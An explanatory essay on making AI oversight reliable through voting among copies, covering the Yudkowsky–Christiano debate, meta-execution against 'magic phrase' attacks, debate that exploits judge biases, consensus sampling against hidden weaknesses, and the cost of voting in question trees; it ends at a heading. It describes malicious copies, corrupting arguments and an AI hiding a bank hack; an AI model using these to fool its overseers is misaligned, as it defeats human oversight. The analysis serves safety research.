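Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, has pressed Christiano on the possibility that a trained imitator differs systematically from the person it imitates. Yudkowsky (2015) discussed an AI that predicts what its overseer would say instead of asking. Suppose the overseer would raise an important objection in about one round out of 100. In any given round, the overseer would most likely say nothing, so it is reasonable for the AI to predict silence every time. But then the AI never predicts the objection, and the result after 100 rounds could be a catastrophe.

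Voting would make this problem worse. Suppose nine copies imitate the overseer perfectly, and each independently raises the objection in 1% of rounds. A single copy would have a 63% chance of objecting at least once in 100 rounds. A majority of the nine would object in the same round in only about one in 800,000 runs of 100 rounds. Majority voting suppresses anything most copies don't say, including both rare errors and rare but correct warnings. A group that stops whenever any copy objects avoids this problem, but it also stops for false alarms.

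Yudkowsky also considered a system that relies on a person to check a plan from ten different angles. The person could understandably miss a problem on any one check, but would normally catch it on at least one of the others. He expected the misses to be correlated, so the ten checks would offer less protection than ten independent ones. But this worried him less than small, systematic departures that add up, as in the example of the missing objection.

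In 2018 MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published his critique of Christiano's plan with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, and asks how quickly this guarantee weakens as the imitation gets worse. He thinks the guarantee would mostly hold if the imitation differed only in being slightly less intelligent, but not if all anyone knew was that people couldn't tell it from the original, because it could then have any harmful property that people can't detect.

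In another exchange that year, he compared the likely flaws to adversarial examples, which are inputs that look normal to a person but make a model fail. He expected any model trained on examples to have such "weird squiggles", and doubted that more computing power would remove them. If a flaw is part of the trained model, every copy has it, and an input that triggers it in one copy will trigger it in the others.

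Christiano largely agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible, but denied that his plan depends on it. In replies MIRI published, he said imperfect imitations may "mess up all over the place", as long as they aren't pursuing some harmful aim of their own. He wanted to ensure this by having a smarter overseer inspect how the model reaches its decisions, and by searching for situations where it would behave badly. In the other exchange, he argued that a model doesn't have to match a complicated pattern of human behaviour exactly. It has to avoid irreversible harm, and it can stay well away from anything that might cause it. He thought there was a more than one in three chance that alignment methods will keep working as AI systems grow, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that they won't.

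Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether "never do anything irreversible" is a simple enough rule for a model to learn without exceptions. Adversarial examples favour Yudkowsky's doubt, since models do fail on inputs that are easy for people. Christiano answers that a wide safety margin makes the task easier than classifying every image correctly. That is plausible, but neither of them had a test that could settle it. If Yudkowsky is right about where the failures come from, a vote of nine offers hardly any protection.

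They also discussed a scheme that looks for untrustworthy models by comparing them. As Yudkowsky describes it in the critique MIRI published, developers train a million varied predictors of human behaviour in the hope that at least one is faithful. Wherever the predictions diverge, they consult a real person and discard the predictors that were wrong. He calculated that a predictor that slips in a bad message only one time in a million would be very hard to catch, because it takes about a million human samples to change the odds against it by a factor of 2.7, and about seven million to reach 1,000 to 1. Christiano thought that cleverer mathematics could reduce this to a handful of samples for each bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about large ensembles, partly because he thought a million predictors wouldn't be enough. If all of them have learned the same quirk, they won't disagree,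 so no one will consult a real person.

Another participant in the second exchange argued that splitting a big task into small decisions and voting on each protects well against scattered random errors, but that a flawed model is more likely to make many related errors at once. Christiano still expected to need some kind of ensemble, because a model that behaves well on every kind of input may occasionally misbehave through its internal randomness. For flaws that all the copies share, he had by then come to rely more on inspecting models and testing their worst behaviour than on adding copies.

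## Questions that mislead every copy

If one copy of Christiano had a rare bad day, the other copies could outvote him. But a clever argument might persuade him to sabotage the project, and if ten copies read that argument, voting would not help because all ten would be persuaded. Christiano uses the term "attack" for a sequence of messages that stops a copy from cooperating. An unlucky question can have the same effect without any attacker.

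### What a vote does to a misleading question

Voting makes errors more likely on a question that misleads most copies. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 90% of the time, a majority vote of three copies is wrong 97.2% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is wrong 99.9% of the time.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, raised this objection in 2019, when Christiano republished his 2016 post. Shah wrote that the scheme seems to assume a small chance of failure on any given input. As a possible answer, he suggested that reliability amplification might deal with failures of motivation, which could affect a copy on any question.

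Shah therefore wondered where such a failure would come from. Christiano intends the copies to see only inputs too small to corrupt them, in which case they should never fail in this way. If some inputs do corrupt them, then the failure does depend on the input. Shah also asked whether anyone would need reliability amplification if methods for controlling a model's worst behaviour worked perfectly. In the newsletter he was still "pretty confused" about what the technique protects against.

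Another reader asked whether the method relies on independent results, since three identical agents can't usefully check one another. Christiano agreed and pointed out that his formal problem requires a benign policy to be benign on all inputs. This makes the problem statement consistent, because it leaves misleading questions to security amplification, but it doesn't explain why a real system's failures wouldn't depend on the input.

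Chance affects a language model both in training and when it writes an answer. A different random start to training might have produced a model with different motives, but developers usually train one model and run many copies of it, so all the copies share the same result. When writing an answer, the model picks each token at random from a set of probabilities, so one copy may fail where another wouldn't, and voting can help. The chance of failure still depends on the prompt, though, so Shah's doubt seems justified. It is more realistic to give each question its own failure rate. Voting helps on questions where that rate is below one half, and some other method has to bring the rate below one half on the rest before voting can help there.

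### How a search finds misleading questions

Training searches for outputs that overseers rate highly, and an output that exploits a weakness in their judgement, or a bug in the interface that collects it, may get a higher rating than any honest one. Training may therefore find these flaws even if random questions would rarely expose them.

Suppose one plan in 10,000 has a flaw of this kind, which makes nearly every copy give it top marks, and a search keeps the plan with the highest rating:

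| Plans searched | Chance that at least one has the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

Having nine copies rate every plan wouldn't help much, because a flawed plan would impress all nine. Averaging their ratings stops an ordinary plan from winning through one lucky score, but this leaves less competition for a plan that scores well because of its flaw.

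An attacker can run the same search on purpose. Christiano therefore prefers to measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input, because the share of random inputs that are bad is a poor predictor of what a search will find.

### Splitting the question so that no copy sees all of it

Security amplification is supposed to multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input, and developers could repeat it after each round of distillation. If each round made bad inputs 100 times harder to find, four rounds would make them 100 million times harder. Even then, the process would remove only weaknesses that came from the original human, so developers would need a separate solution for weaknesses that training introduces.

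Christiano proposes *meta-execution*, in which some copies look at small pieces of the input and the others work with messages those copies write about the pieces. No copy looks at the whole input. An attacker controls the input but has much less control over the messages.

To argue that this helps, Christiano needs a measure of how complicated a question is. He imagines picking questions at random by a mixture of strategies, such as typing random characters or thinking of events in his life. Half of the time he uses one particular strategy, which is to generate a random question and pick one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces question Q, the question's complexity is

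k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

If complexity is measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit question turns up about once in a million draws. The hope is that even the simplest attack is more complex than the basic questions that copies can't split further. The group could then break any attack into pieces too simple to be attacks.

This requires sub-questions to be simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano's example is "when did [a] happen?", which could come up in answering whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Many questions lead to this sub-question, so the random process produces it often. If Q′ is a sub-question of several questions Qᵢ, each of which has N sub-questions, then

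µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

The formula includes the 2 because Christiano uses the sub-question strategy half of the time. Suppose N is 16 and 1,000 equally probable questions lead to Q′. Then Q′ is at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as probable as any one of them, which makes it about 5 bits simpler. If only ten questions lead to Q′, the formula guarantees no progress. With 16 sub-questions, each must therefore omit about 5 bits of information about the question it came from. Christiano was sure this definition of complexity wasn't the right one and expected someone to find a better one.

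He also considered how to test whether simple questions are safe. A person working full time who generates a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He suspected that a little selection would find attacks between ten and 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would let a team check whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ random questions not to contain one, and fairly unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰. He was therefore very unsure where attacks would begin between about 27 bits (10⁸ questions) and 100 bits (10³⁰).

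If 10⁸ randomly drawn questions contained no attacks, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10⁸ such questions are attacks, provided they could recognise one. A phrase that makes someone panic is easy to notice, but a tester convinced by a bad argument will probably report that the argument was good.

### Turning a certain failure into a chance failure

Christiano's clearest example is a "magic phrase". Suppose the overseer fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the words "not playing solitaire". Every copy that sees the phrase fails, so voting doesn't help, and nobody can filter the phrase out because nobody knows what it is.

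Under meta-execution, a copy would receive only a message such as "the string with list of characters [x]". Other copies would divide the string into words, and each word would go to one copy, which would answer questions about it. The group could then work out that the sentence denies that someone is doing a certain activity, without any copy reading the whole sentence. Doing this for every word of a long message would be very slow, so Christiano would split the message into sentences in one round, and into words only in later rounds.

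The copies might still write the phrase themselves, so Christiano suggests that they behave partly at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation where the copies probably write the phrase despite this randomness. If the attacker can't, the phrase appears only occasionally, and reliability amplification can reduce the remaining risk. The method can't protect an overseer that fails on a phrase as common as "one more", and he thinks it fair to give up on such an overseer.

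Shah describes a simple form of this randomness, in which a copy drafts many wordings of a sub-question and picks one of them at random. If only one wording triggers the failure and a majority of nine copies decides, the figures are:

| Wordings to choose from | Chance that one copy fails | Chance that a majority of nine fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 14% |
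| 5 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.09% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.003% |

Each copy has to choose its own wording of the question. If the group picks one wording for all nine copies, they succeed or fail together, so if one wording in ten is misleading, the group still fails 10% of the time.

### Arguments that survive being taken apart

Rewording doesn't help much against an argument that is more convincing than it should be, because someone eventually has to judge the argument itself. Christiano hopes that copies could judge it abstractly, by working out how to check whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b while other copies hold the contents of x, a and b. This would replace reading the conclusion and premises and asking whether the step feels right. Another group could review a record of those steps and judge whether they were a good reason to be convinced.

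An attacker might build an argument that convinces the first copies, the copies that review their reasoning, and so on at every level. Christiano recognised that such an argument would limit security however many rounds developers ran. He found it hard to construct a plausible example, and thought that passing every review would be strong evidence that an argument convinces people for good reasons. But the evidence is strong only if the reviews have different weaknesses. Passing ten reviews is hardly better evidence than passing one if the same model conducts them all and the argument exploits its blind spot.

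Splitting also keeps overseers from using some of what they know. Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, gave the example of translation. People translate sentences using knowledge they can't put into words, and they can't use it if they see only fragments. Christiano accepts the loss. After enough rounds, he says, the system may have no knowledge of French and need a dictionary. In effect, splitting replaces the human with an "impoverished overseer" that can answer only the billion most common questions. Enough copies of this overseer might still work out anything important, but he left that open.

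*Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a reply to Christiano, extends the translation example to understanding requests and being helpful. A copy that reads a request in fragments may not notice that the request is ambiguous, and may take it too literally. The system could try to learn from people outside the group, but this has the same difficulty, because showing them large pieces of a problem may corrupt them, while small pieces don't let them use all they know.

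Christiano answers that incompetence is a smaller danger than bad intent. In one example from the exchange, someone asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank without knowing that the user considers this wrong. He counts this as a competence failure, which he thinks a system could probably learn to avoid and could recover from. It would be much worse if the AI hid the hack so that the user couldn't correct it. But competence and good intent may conflict. Another participant suggested that giving overseers more information could make them competent but corruptible, while restricting them to very little could keep them well-intentioned but leave them incompetent. The participant was unsure whether any point in between is good enough.

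A group of copies can also go wrong even when each one gives a reasonable answer. Suppose one copy answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" The second copy takes the first answer as final, so it may plan to overcome the user's objections. Voting on either answer would not reveal the problem. Christiano recommends asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values, because the answer can then include checking with the user.

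He later added a note to his 2016 proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution alone clearly can't work. The idea has since attracted little attention. A reader who searched the forum LessWrong found one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in three years.

### Tolerating wrong answers in unknown places

More recent work approaches the same problem through debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about a question, and a human or a model that predicts human judgements picks the winner. In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched an argument that a system trained this way could be safe enough for research inside an AI company. The argument assumes that judges' random errors average out during training. Systematic errors remain, for example when a claim appeals to a judge's biases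 or emotions, and debaters can learn to exploit them.

The sketch includes an extra check on each research paper that the system produces. A checker model debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it is judged true every time. If a false claim passes each debate 10% of the time by chance, it passes all three of three debates once in 1,000 cases. But if the claim exploits a bias and passes each debate 95% of the time, it passes all of ten debates about 60% of the time.

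UK AISI addresses such claims in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also from 2025. Asking a person the same question repeatedly removes noise from the answers. If the person is consistently wrong about it, the system has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Nobody knows in advance which questions these are, so the proposal assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. (Here ε measures the share of questions that people get wrong, whereas earlier it was the chance that one copy fails.)

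One debater, Alice, tries to show that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may replace the human answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument holds up whatever Bob replaces. Bob could correct exactly the answers that people got wrong, so an argument that survives every permitted set of replacements would also survive if all the human answers were right.

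Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%. Bob can then replace the answers to ten of them. If Alice's case depends on a single human answer, Bob can replace it and she loses, even if she is right. She needs about 11 arguments that are each sufficient on their own and share no questions, so that at least one survives.

A reader described a case where this seems hopeless. Suppose Alice has to show whether a particular computer program ever stops, and the judge can answer this question for any program. Only a tiny fraction of all the possible answers are relevant to her program, so Bob can replace every one of them. The rule may therefore suit claims with support from many different areas, but reject true claims that depend on a few specialised facts.

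The method also depends on which questions the error rate ε covers. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards that 1%, and then every human answer would be wrong. UK AISI points out that developers can observe which questions the debaters ask. Developers still have to assume that people are rarely wrong on those questions.

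Bob's list of replacements would be far too long to write down, so UK AISI suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after he has seen the main question. Cliff decides whether to reject each human answer, and the developers reset him every time so that one decision can't influence the next. They can sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. The weakness is that Cliff must work out a good strategy before the debate begins.

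A reader asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known right answers to compare with. According to the reply, a team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and developers can use these to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong, provided they know which questions to sample. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly. The reply included the caveat that this second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the system can tolerate, which may be well below the rate at which people are wrong. If judges are wrong on 3% of questions but the system works only with ε at 1% or less, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the procedure wouldn't reveal this.

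### Making the overseers differ

A simpler response is to use overseers who are misled by different questions. Suppose each of two overseers is misled by one question in 10,000, and a plan needs approval from both. If their errors are independent, about one question in 100 million misleads both. If half of the questions that mislead one also mislead the other, one in 20,000 misleads both, so adding the second overseer only halves the risk.

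Adding a second overseer can protect much better against accidents than against an attacker who can test each overseer separately. Suppose each overseer is misled by a different phrase, and finding either phrase takes 100 million attempts. Finding a random message that contains both would take about 10¹⁶ attempts. But the attacker can search for each phrase separately and then put both in one message, which takes only about 200 million attempts, twice as many as for one overseer.

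The easiest way to make copies differ is to change their prompts. When Khedar and colleagues added definitions to their prompt, one model changed its choice in at least 20 of the 50 cases. If some copies had used the original prompt and others the new one, their disagreement would have given a developer a good reason to check the wording. Rewording can expose a misleading prompt even when it isn't clear which version is better.

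Copies can also use different information, or split a question in different ways. Suppose the handbook in the salt and sugar example has an extra zero in the number of grams of salt that dissolve in a litre of water. Some copies could instead look up what percentage of a saturated solution is salt or sugar. They would find about 26% for salt and 67% for sugar, and correctly conclude that sugar is more soluble. The error in the other table wouldn't affect them, although a handbook with one mistake may contain others.

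Different models share many mistakes, but their disagreements can still reveal some misleading questions. In the test of Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues, at least one model had the right answer in about 43 of the roughly 48 cases where the majority failed. But on about two thirds of all the questions, some models were right and others wrong, so investigating every disagreement would have meant reviewing most of the test. Adding people to the group may help more than adding another model, because people make some mistakes for different reasons. However, people also share some biases with models trained on human writing.

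*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) proposes comparing the probabilities that models give to an output instead of asking the models to judge it. This is useful for harms that nobody can detect by inspection, such as a hidden weakness in a program or a secret message in a picture of a cat. A generative model can compute how likely it was to produce exactly that picture, which a person could not do for their own drawing. If one model readily produces an output that another would almost never produce, that is a reason not to use it.

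For any set of unsafe outputs, Kalai's method guarantees that the chance of producing one is at most a fixed multiple of the safer model's chance. Suppose the multiple is ten. If one model inserts a hidden weakness 10% of the time and the other does so one time in a billion, the combination does so at most one time in 100 million. The method works without anyone knowing which model is safer. But if the safer model produces harmful text 5% of the time, the limit is 50%, so the guarantee is of little use against common failures.

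The system may also refuse to answer, and it does so more often when the models' outputs overlap less. If two models never produce the same output, it always refuses. The models therefore need different flaws but similar good answers. The mathematical guarantee also requires at least one model that is very unlikely to cause the harm. If both models learned the same hidden weakness from the same training data, both give the harmful output a high probability, and comparing them doesn't reveal the weakness.

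### When the minority is right

On some misleading questions, a few voters know the right answer and also know that most people get it wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) devised a rule that uses what these voters know about other people's answers. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than predicted.

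One of their examples is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The correct answer is no, because the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 people out of 100 say yes and expect 90% of the others to agree. The other 35 say no but expect 75% to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. On average, people predict that about 15% will say no. The real figure is 35%, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins, even though most people said yes.

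The rule works because more people choose an answer when it is true than when it is false. Suppose 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% say yes given that it isn't. People who are unsure whether it is the capital predict that between 65% and 95% will say yes. The actual figure, 65%, is below the average prediction, so the rule picks "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, the actual figure would be 95%, above the average prediction, and the rule would pick "yes".

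Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting. Their proof assumes a large group whose members reason correctly about what others are likely to know. The rule also works only if somebody gives the right answer, so it can't help when a question misleads every copy.

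Christiano's rare malicious copy would be a much worse problem for this rule than for a majority vote. Suppose eight good copies reject a dangerous plan and expect 99% of copies to do the same. One malicious copy approves the plan and also predicts, accurately, that 99% will reject it. The predicted approval is 1% and the actual approval is 11%, so approval is surprisingly popular and the group approves the plan. If each copy has a 1% chance of being malicious, at least one of the nine will be malicious 8.6% of the time, so the group would approve dangerous plans more than eight times as often as a single copy would.

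A copy that had misread the plan would usually expect the others to agree with it, and the rule would still reject the plan. But the rule doesn't distinguish a malicious copy from an expert, because both knowingly give an unpopular answer. Developers could have a person review the question when an answer is surprisingly popular, without letting the group act on that answer by itself.

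## Where to vote in a tree and what it costs

In a question-answering tree, the copies can vote on every answer or only on the final one. Even with the same number of consultations, voting on every answer almost never fails, while voting only on the final one usually does.

In an example tree, the original question is split into ten sub-questions, and the splitting continues in the same way for six levels. The tree contains 1,111,111 questions, a million of them at the bottom. The example assumes that three copies take part in each vote, that each copy fails independently once in a million consultations, and that one bad answer anywhere spoils the whole tree. The figures for this tree are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

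| Design | Consultations | Chance that the final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One tree, no voting | 1.1 million | 67% |
| Three whole trees, one vote at the top | 3.3 million | 75% |
| A vote at every question, with shared sub-answers | 3.3 million | 3 in a million |
| A vote at every question, with each copy asking its own sub-questions | 2.3 billion | 3 in a trillion |

### Voting at the root or at every question

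Three whole trees do worse than one because each tree is more likely to be wrong than right, so a majority vote makes errors more common. The 75% figure assumes that wrong trees agree with one another. If they never agree, the right answer still gets two votes only 25% of the time, and the rest of the time there is no majority. In that case, running trees until two agree would take about six trees on average, or 6.8 million consultations.

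Trees may give the same wrong answer more often than one would expect, even if the mistakes within them are independent. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes how this happened in programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Suppose the top question is whether any step of a plan is dangerous, and a copy raises a false alarm about one step. This changes the final answer only if the plan is safe, because if another step really is dangerous, the answer is "yes" anyway. If one plan in ten is safe, false alarms will make two trees wrong together ten times as often as they would if the trees' wrong answers were independent. Voting on each step would catch these errors separately.

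When the copies vote at every question, a vote goes wrong only if two of the three fail on the same question. The chance of that is about three in a trillion per question, so the total risk over 1.1 million questions is about three in a million. The three failures that would have ruined three separate trees now do no harm if they fall on different questions.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) worked this out for computer hardware in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. A machine that has to run for its average time to failure finishes the job 37% of the time. By their formula, running three such machines and voting on the result lowers the success rate to 31%. Dividing the machine into 60 modules, tripling each one and voting on each module's output raises it to 95%.

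The tree doesn't need a vote at every question to gain from this. In the designs below, the copies vote at the top and at one other level, and each copy works alone between votes. All of them use 3.3 million consultations:

| Questions the copies vote on | Questions each copy answers alone before a lower vote | Chance that the final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the top only) | no lower vote | 75% |
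| 11 | 111,111 | 27% |
| 101 | 11,111 | 3.6% |
| 1,001 | 1,111 | 0.37% |
| 10,001 | 111 | 0.037% |

So about a thousand votes remove nearly all of the risk, provided that they fall halfway down the tree.

With less reliable copies, long stretches between votes also require much more computation. Meyerson and colleagues calculated the computation needed to sample answers to a block of steps until one answer is far enough ahead in votes. If copies fail on 1% of steps, few get a long block entirely right, so the group needs many samples to get enough correct ones. By their formula, voting every 100 steps takes about 2.7 times as much computation as voting at every step, and voting every 1,000 steps takes about 23,000 times as much.

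### Who counts the votes

A program can count yes-or-no votes almost without error. If the answers are paragraphs, another copy may have to decide which ones agree, and that copy can fail too. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) compared this problem to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

If one judge compares the answers at each question and fails once in a million times, the tree has 1.1 million chances to fail at the comparisons alone, and the risk is back to 67%. Voting at only 1,001 questions lowers the total risk to about 0.47%. Lyons and Vanderkulk found a similar limit in hardware, where dividing a machine into ever smaller modules eventually makes it less reliable because it needs so many voting circuits.

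They found this limit even though their design had three voting circuits for each trio of modules. Tripling the voting circuits still helps, because the machine can survive one faulty circuit. In the tree, each copy that receives sub-answers would compare them itself, so a mistaken comparison would mislead only that copy, and the other two could outvote it. The risk then falls to about 0.004%, even if comparisons are as fallible as answers. Counting each comparison as a consultation doubles the total to 6.7 million. Someone still has to compare the last three answers, but only once.

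### Shared and separate sub-answers

In the lower-compute version of voting at every question, the three copies working on a question receive the same ten sub-answers. This requires them to agree on the same ten sub-questions, and the figure of three in a million is calculated as if they always do. If one copy chose the sub-questions each time and failed once in a million, the chance of at least one bad choice among the tree's 111,111 splits would be 10.5%.

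The copies can also vote on how to split questions. Three proposals and three ballots for each split add about 670,000 consultations, bringing the total to 4.0 million. If good copies always block a bad proposal, the added risk is negligible. If a lone bad copy gets its proposal accepted one time in 30, the tree fails about 1.1% of the time, thousands of times as often as the table suggests.

A bad split that all three copies accept is worse than a bad answer from one of them, because all three then work carefully on the wrong sub-questions. For example, they might check a drug's dose and price but not the patient's allergies. The programs that Bishop reviewed had a similar weakness in their shared specifications. In one project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a reactor. The faults found in testing all came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements,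 not from design or coding, and two of them appeared in two of the three programs.

Later projects specified in advance where the programs would compare results, and sent every correction of the specification to all the teams. Bishop reports that one of these projects had no specification faults left after testing. A group of overseers could do the same by letting any copy object that a sub-question is missing and sending the corrected list to all three copies.

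Alternatively, each copy can choose its own sub-questions, so that a bad split or a bad sub-answer affects only one copy. But three copies with ten sub-questions each ask 30 questions, and each of those questions again takes three copies, so the number of consultations grows thirtyfold per level instead of tenfold. At the bottom, the tree uses 2,187 consultations for each of the original million questions.

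John von Neumann ran into this problem in the 1950s, when he proved that a network of unreliable parts could compute reliably. His first construction, in *Probabilistic Logics*, builds three copies of everything that feeds into a part, so each extra step in the longest chain roughly triples the size of the network, which he called "impractical". His second construction replaces each wire with a bundle of wires and repeatedly restores the bundle to its majority state, so the redundancy doesn't multiply with depth. This resembles the design with shared sub-answers, but it can still need a lot of redundancy. In Shannon's example, reducing an error rate of one in 200 to 10⁻²⁰ takes 60,000-fold redundancy, whereas a vote of 23 copies would be enough if the counting were perfectly reliable.

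Separate sub-answers are a poor way to prevent chance failures. Seven copies per question with shared sub-answers need only 7.8 million consultations and fail far less often than once in a trillion. Separation is worth the extra consultations only if bad splits or other shared mistakes are the main worry, and even then the whole tree doesn't need it. Letting the three copies choose their own sub-questions only at the top, and share sub-answers below that, requires 10 million consultations. Separating the top two levels takes 30 million.

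Voting less often also lets the copies work more independently, without any extra consultations. In the design with 1,001 votes, the copies must agree only on how to split the top 111 questions, and below those each copy can divide its block of 1,111 questions in its own way. This design seems the better compromise when the copies are very reliable, since a person could review all 111 splits.

### Paying for the tree during training

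Distillation avoids building the whole tree. To answer a training question, a group splits it once into ten sub-questions and asks the previous model, which has already learned to do the work of the lower levels. With three copies at each question, this takes 33 consultations, no matter how deep the equivalent tree is. A new model then learns to give the group's answer in a single consultation.

Six rounds of training replace the six levels of splitting. With 100,000 training questions per round, the six rounds take 19.8 million consultations, as many as six full trees with voting. Training therefore takes more consultations than building a tree if a developer needs only one answer, but far fewer if the developer needs thousands. The total leaves out the computation for training, and realistic work may need many more examples.

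In Christiano and colleagues' puzzle experiments, producing one training answer took three to ten calls to the current model and as many to a second model that had learned to imitate how the expert split questions. They used each answer about ten times in training, so producing the answers roughly doubled the total computation. The expert, which was a program, had to supply 6,000 to 24,000 splits, depending on the puzzle. A person taking five minutes per split would need 500 to 2,000 hours.

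Their results don't show that training can preserve a failure rate of one in a million. They moved on to larger puzzles once the model matched 85% of its training answers, and the model was always less accurate than the group it imitated. Copies of a distilled model have the same errors, so a developer would want to test each distilled model before building on it. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million questions, the developer needs it to answer about three million test questions without a failure. If a group has to supply the correct answers, using 33 consultations for each, one such test takes 99 million consultations, five times as many as all six rounds of training.

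### Waiting time and total work

If each consultation lasts ten seconds, the full tree's 3.3 million consultations take 386 days one after another. If all the copies at each level work at the same time, the answer arrives after about 70 seconds, but the bottom level needs three million copies at once.

In practice, each level has to wait for its slowest copies. *The Tail at Scale*, an article about Google's web services, describes a server that usually responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second on one request in 100. A task that needs answers from 100 such servers takes more than a second 63% of the time.

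Voting can shorten the wait, because once two answers match, the third isn't needed. Suppose 1% of consultations are slow. Without voting, a copy that needs ten sub-answers has a 9.6% chance of being held up. If three copies start on each sub-question and the first two to finish agree, the chance is 0.3%.

This is a reason to consult the third copy even when it is unlikely to change the result. Consulting it only when the first two disagree would reduce the tree's total from 3.3 million consultations to 2.2 million. But the group would have to wait for both of the first two copies on every sub-question, and the chance of a delay would rise to 18%.

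A method that uses less computing is to send a duplicate request only when a response is late. In one of Google's tests, which read 1,000 values from 100 servers, this reduced the delay that only one read in 1,000 exceeded from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, while adding just 2% more requests. The method works when the cause of the delay affects only one server. If the question is slow to answer, a duplicate will be slow too, just as a misleading question misleads every copy of an overseer.

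### Reserving votes for the questions that matter

Voting reduces the risk most at the bottom of the tree, where most consultations happen. If the copies voted on every question except the million at the bottom, the example tree would still fail 63% of the time, because any bad answer makes the whole tree fail. Voting only at the bottom would leave a 10.5% risk from the levels above. The most important questions seem to be near the top, and voting there adds few consultations.

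Selective voting works better if most errors are harmless. Suppose only one question in 100 can spoil the tree's final answer if answered wrongly, and someone knows which questions those are. Voting on those 11,111 questions adds 2% to the work of a tree without votes, and the risk of a wrong final answer falls to about three in 100 million. If whoever sorts the questions misses one dangerous question in 100, the risk is about one in 9,000. That is still low, but nearly all of it comes from the missed questions.

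Developers could also use fewer votes on easy questions. *dVoting* (2026), a study of language models that generate many tokens in parallel, found that repeated answers agree more often on easier questions. Taking fewer samples on those questions loses little accuracy. Agreement is a risky guide for an overseer, though, because copies also agree when they share a mistake.

Voting sometimes barely improves accuracy. In tests on legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that a vote among three answers to the same prompt cost exactly three times as much as a single answer and changed four models' accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points on 30 test items. One model gave the same answer all twelve times on every item, so voting could not affect its results. A developer can check whether a model's answers vary by repeating a few dozen questions before paying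 for votes on a million.

### Human hours and model calls

The cost of a vote depends on the price of each call as well as the number of calls. If copies of a model fail 1% of the time, a vote that ends when one answer leads by four takes about 4.08 calls on average. A model that never failed would need only one call, so it would be cheaper only if its price per call were less than about four times as high. Meyerson and colleagues used a similar calculation to choose a small model for their million-step task, and estimated that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

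People are too slow for most of the work. At five minutes per question, 3.3 million consultations take about 278,000 hours, or 139 years of full-time work. If a person costs $30 an hour and a model call costs one cent (round numbers, not current rates), the tree would cost $8.3 million with people and $33,000 with a model.

When models disagree, asking more copies is cheaper than paying a person to settle the question. Suppose each copy fails once in 10,000 consultations, a hundred times as often as before. Two copies answer each question at a total cost of $22,000 and disagree on about 222 questions. A person who settles these correctly needs 18.5 hours and costs $555. The tree then fails 1.1% of the time, when both copies give the same wrong answer. Asking more copies until one answer leads by two, instead of using a person, gives practically the same failure rate for less than $5.

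Human time is therefore better used on mistakes that the copies share, which more votes can't remove. These mistakes are hard to find. Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated where to use a limited number of checks when nine copies vote. In their model, each copy is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten a shared failure makes errors much more common. The checker, which could be a person, is wrong 2% of the time.

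If each copy is wrong 80% of the time during a shared failure, it is best to check close votes. This reduces the group's error rate from 11.6% to 7.9%, compared with 9.1% for the same number of random checks. If that figure is 90%, checking close votes is worse than checking at random. About a quarter of unanimous verdicts are then wrong, and checking those first works best, lowering the error rate to 6.7%. A developer who doesn't know how strong the shared failures are should probably have people check some close votes and some questions on which all nine copies agree.

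## A million-step test with language models

In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues tested voting at every step of a task so long that even a very reliable model would almost certainly make a mistake. Their system, MAKER, made 1,048,575 moves in a row without an error. This is good evidence that voting can remove chance failures on a large scale, though the task suited voting unusually well.

### Moving 20 disks

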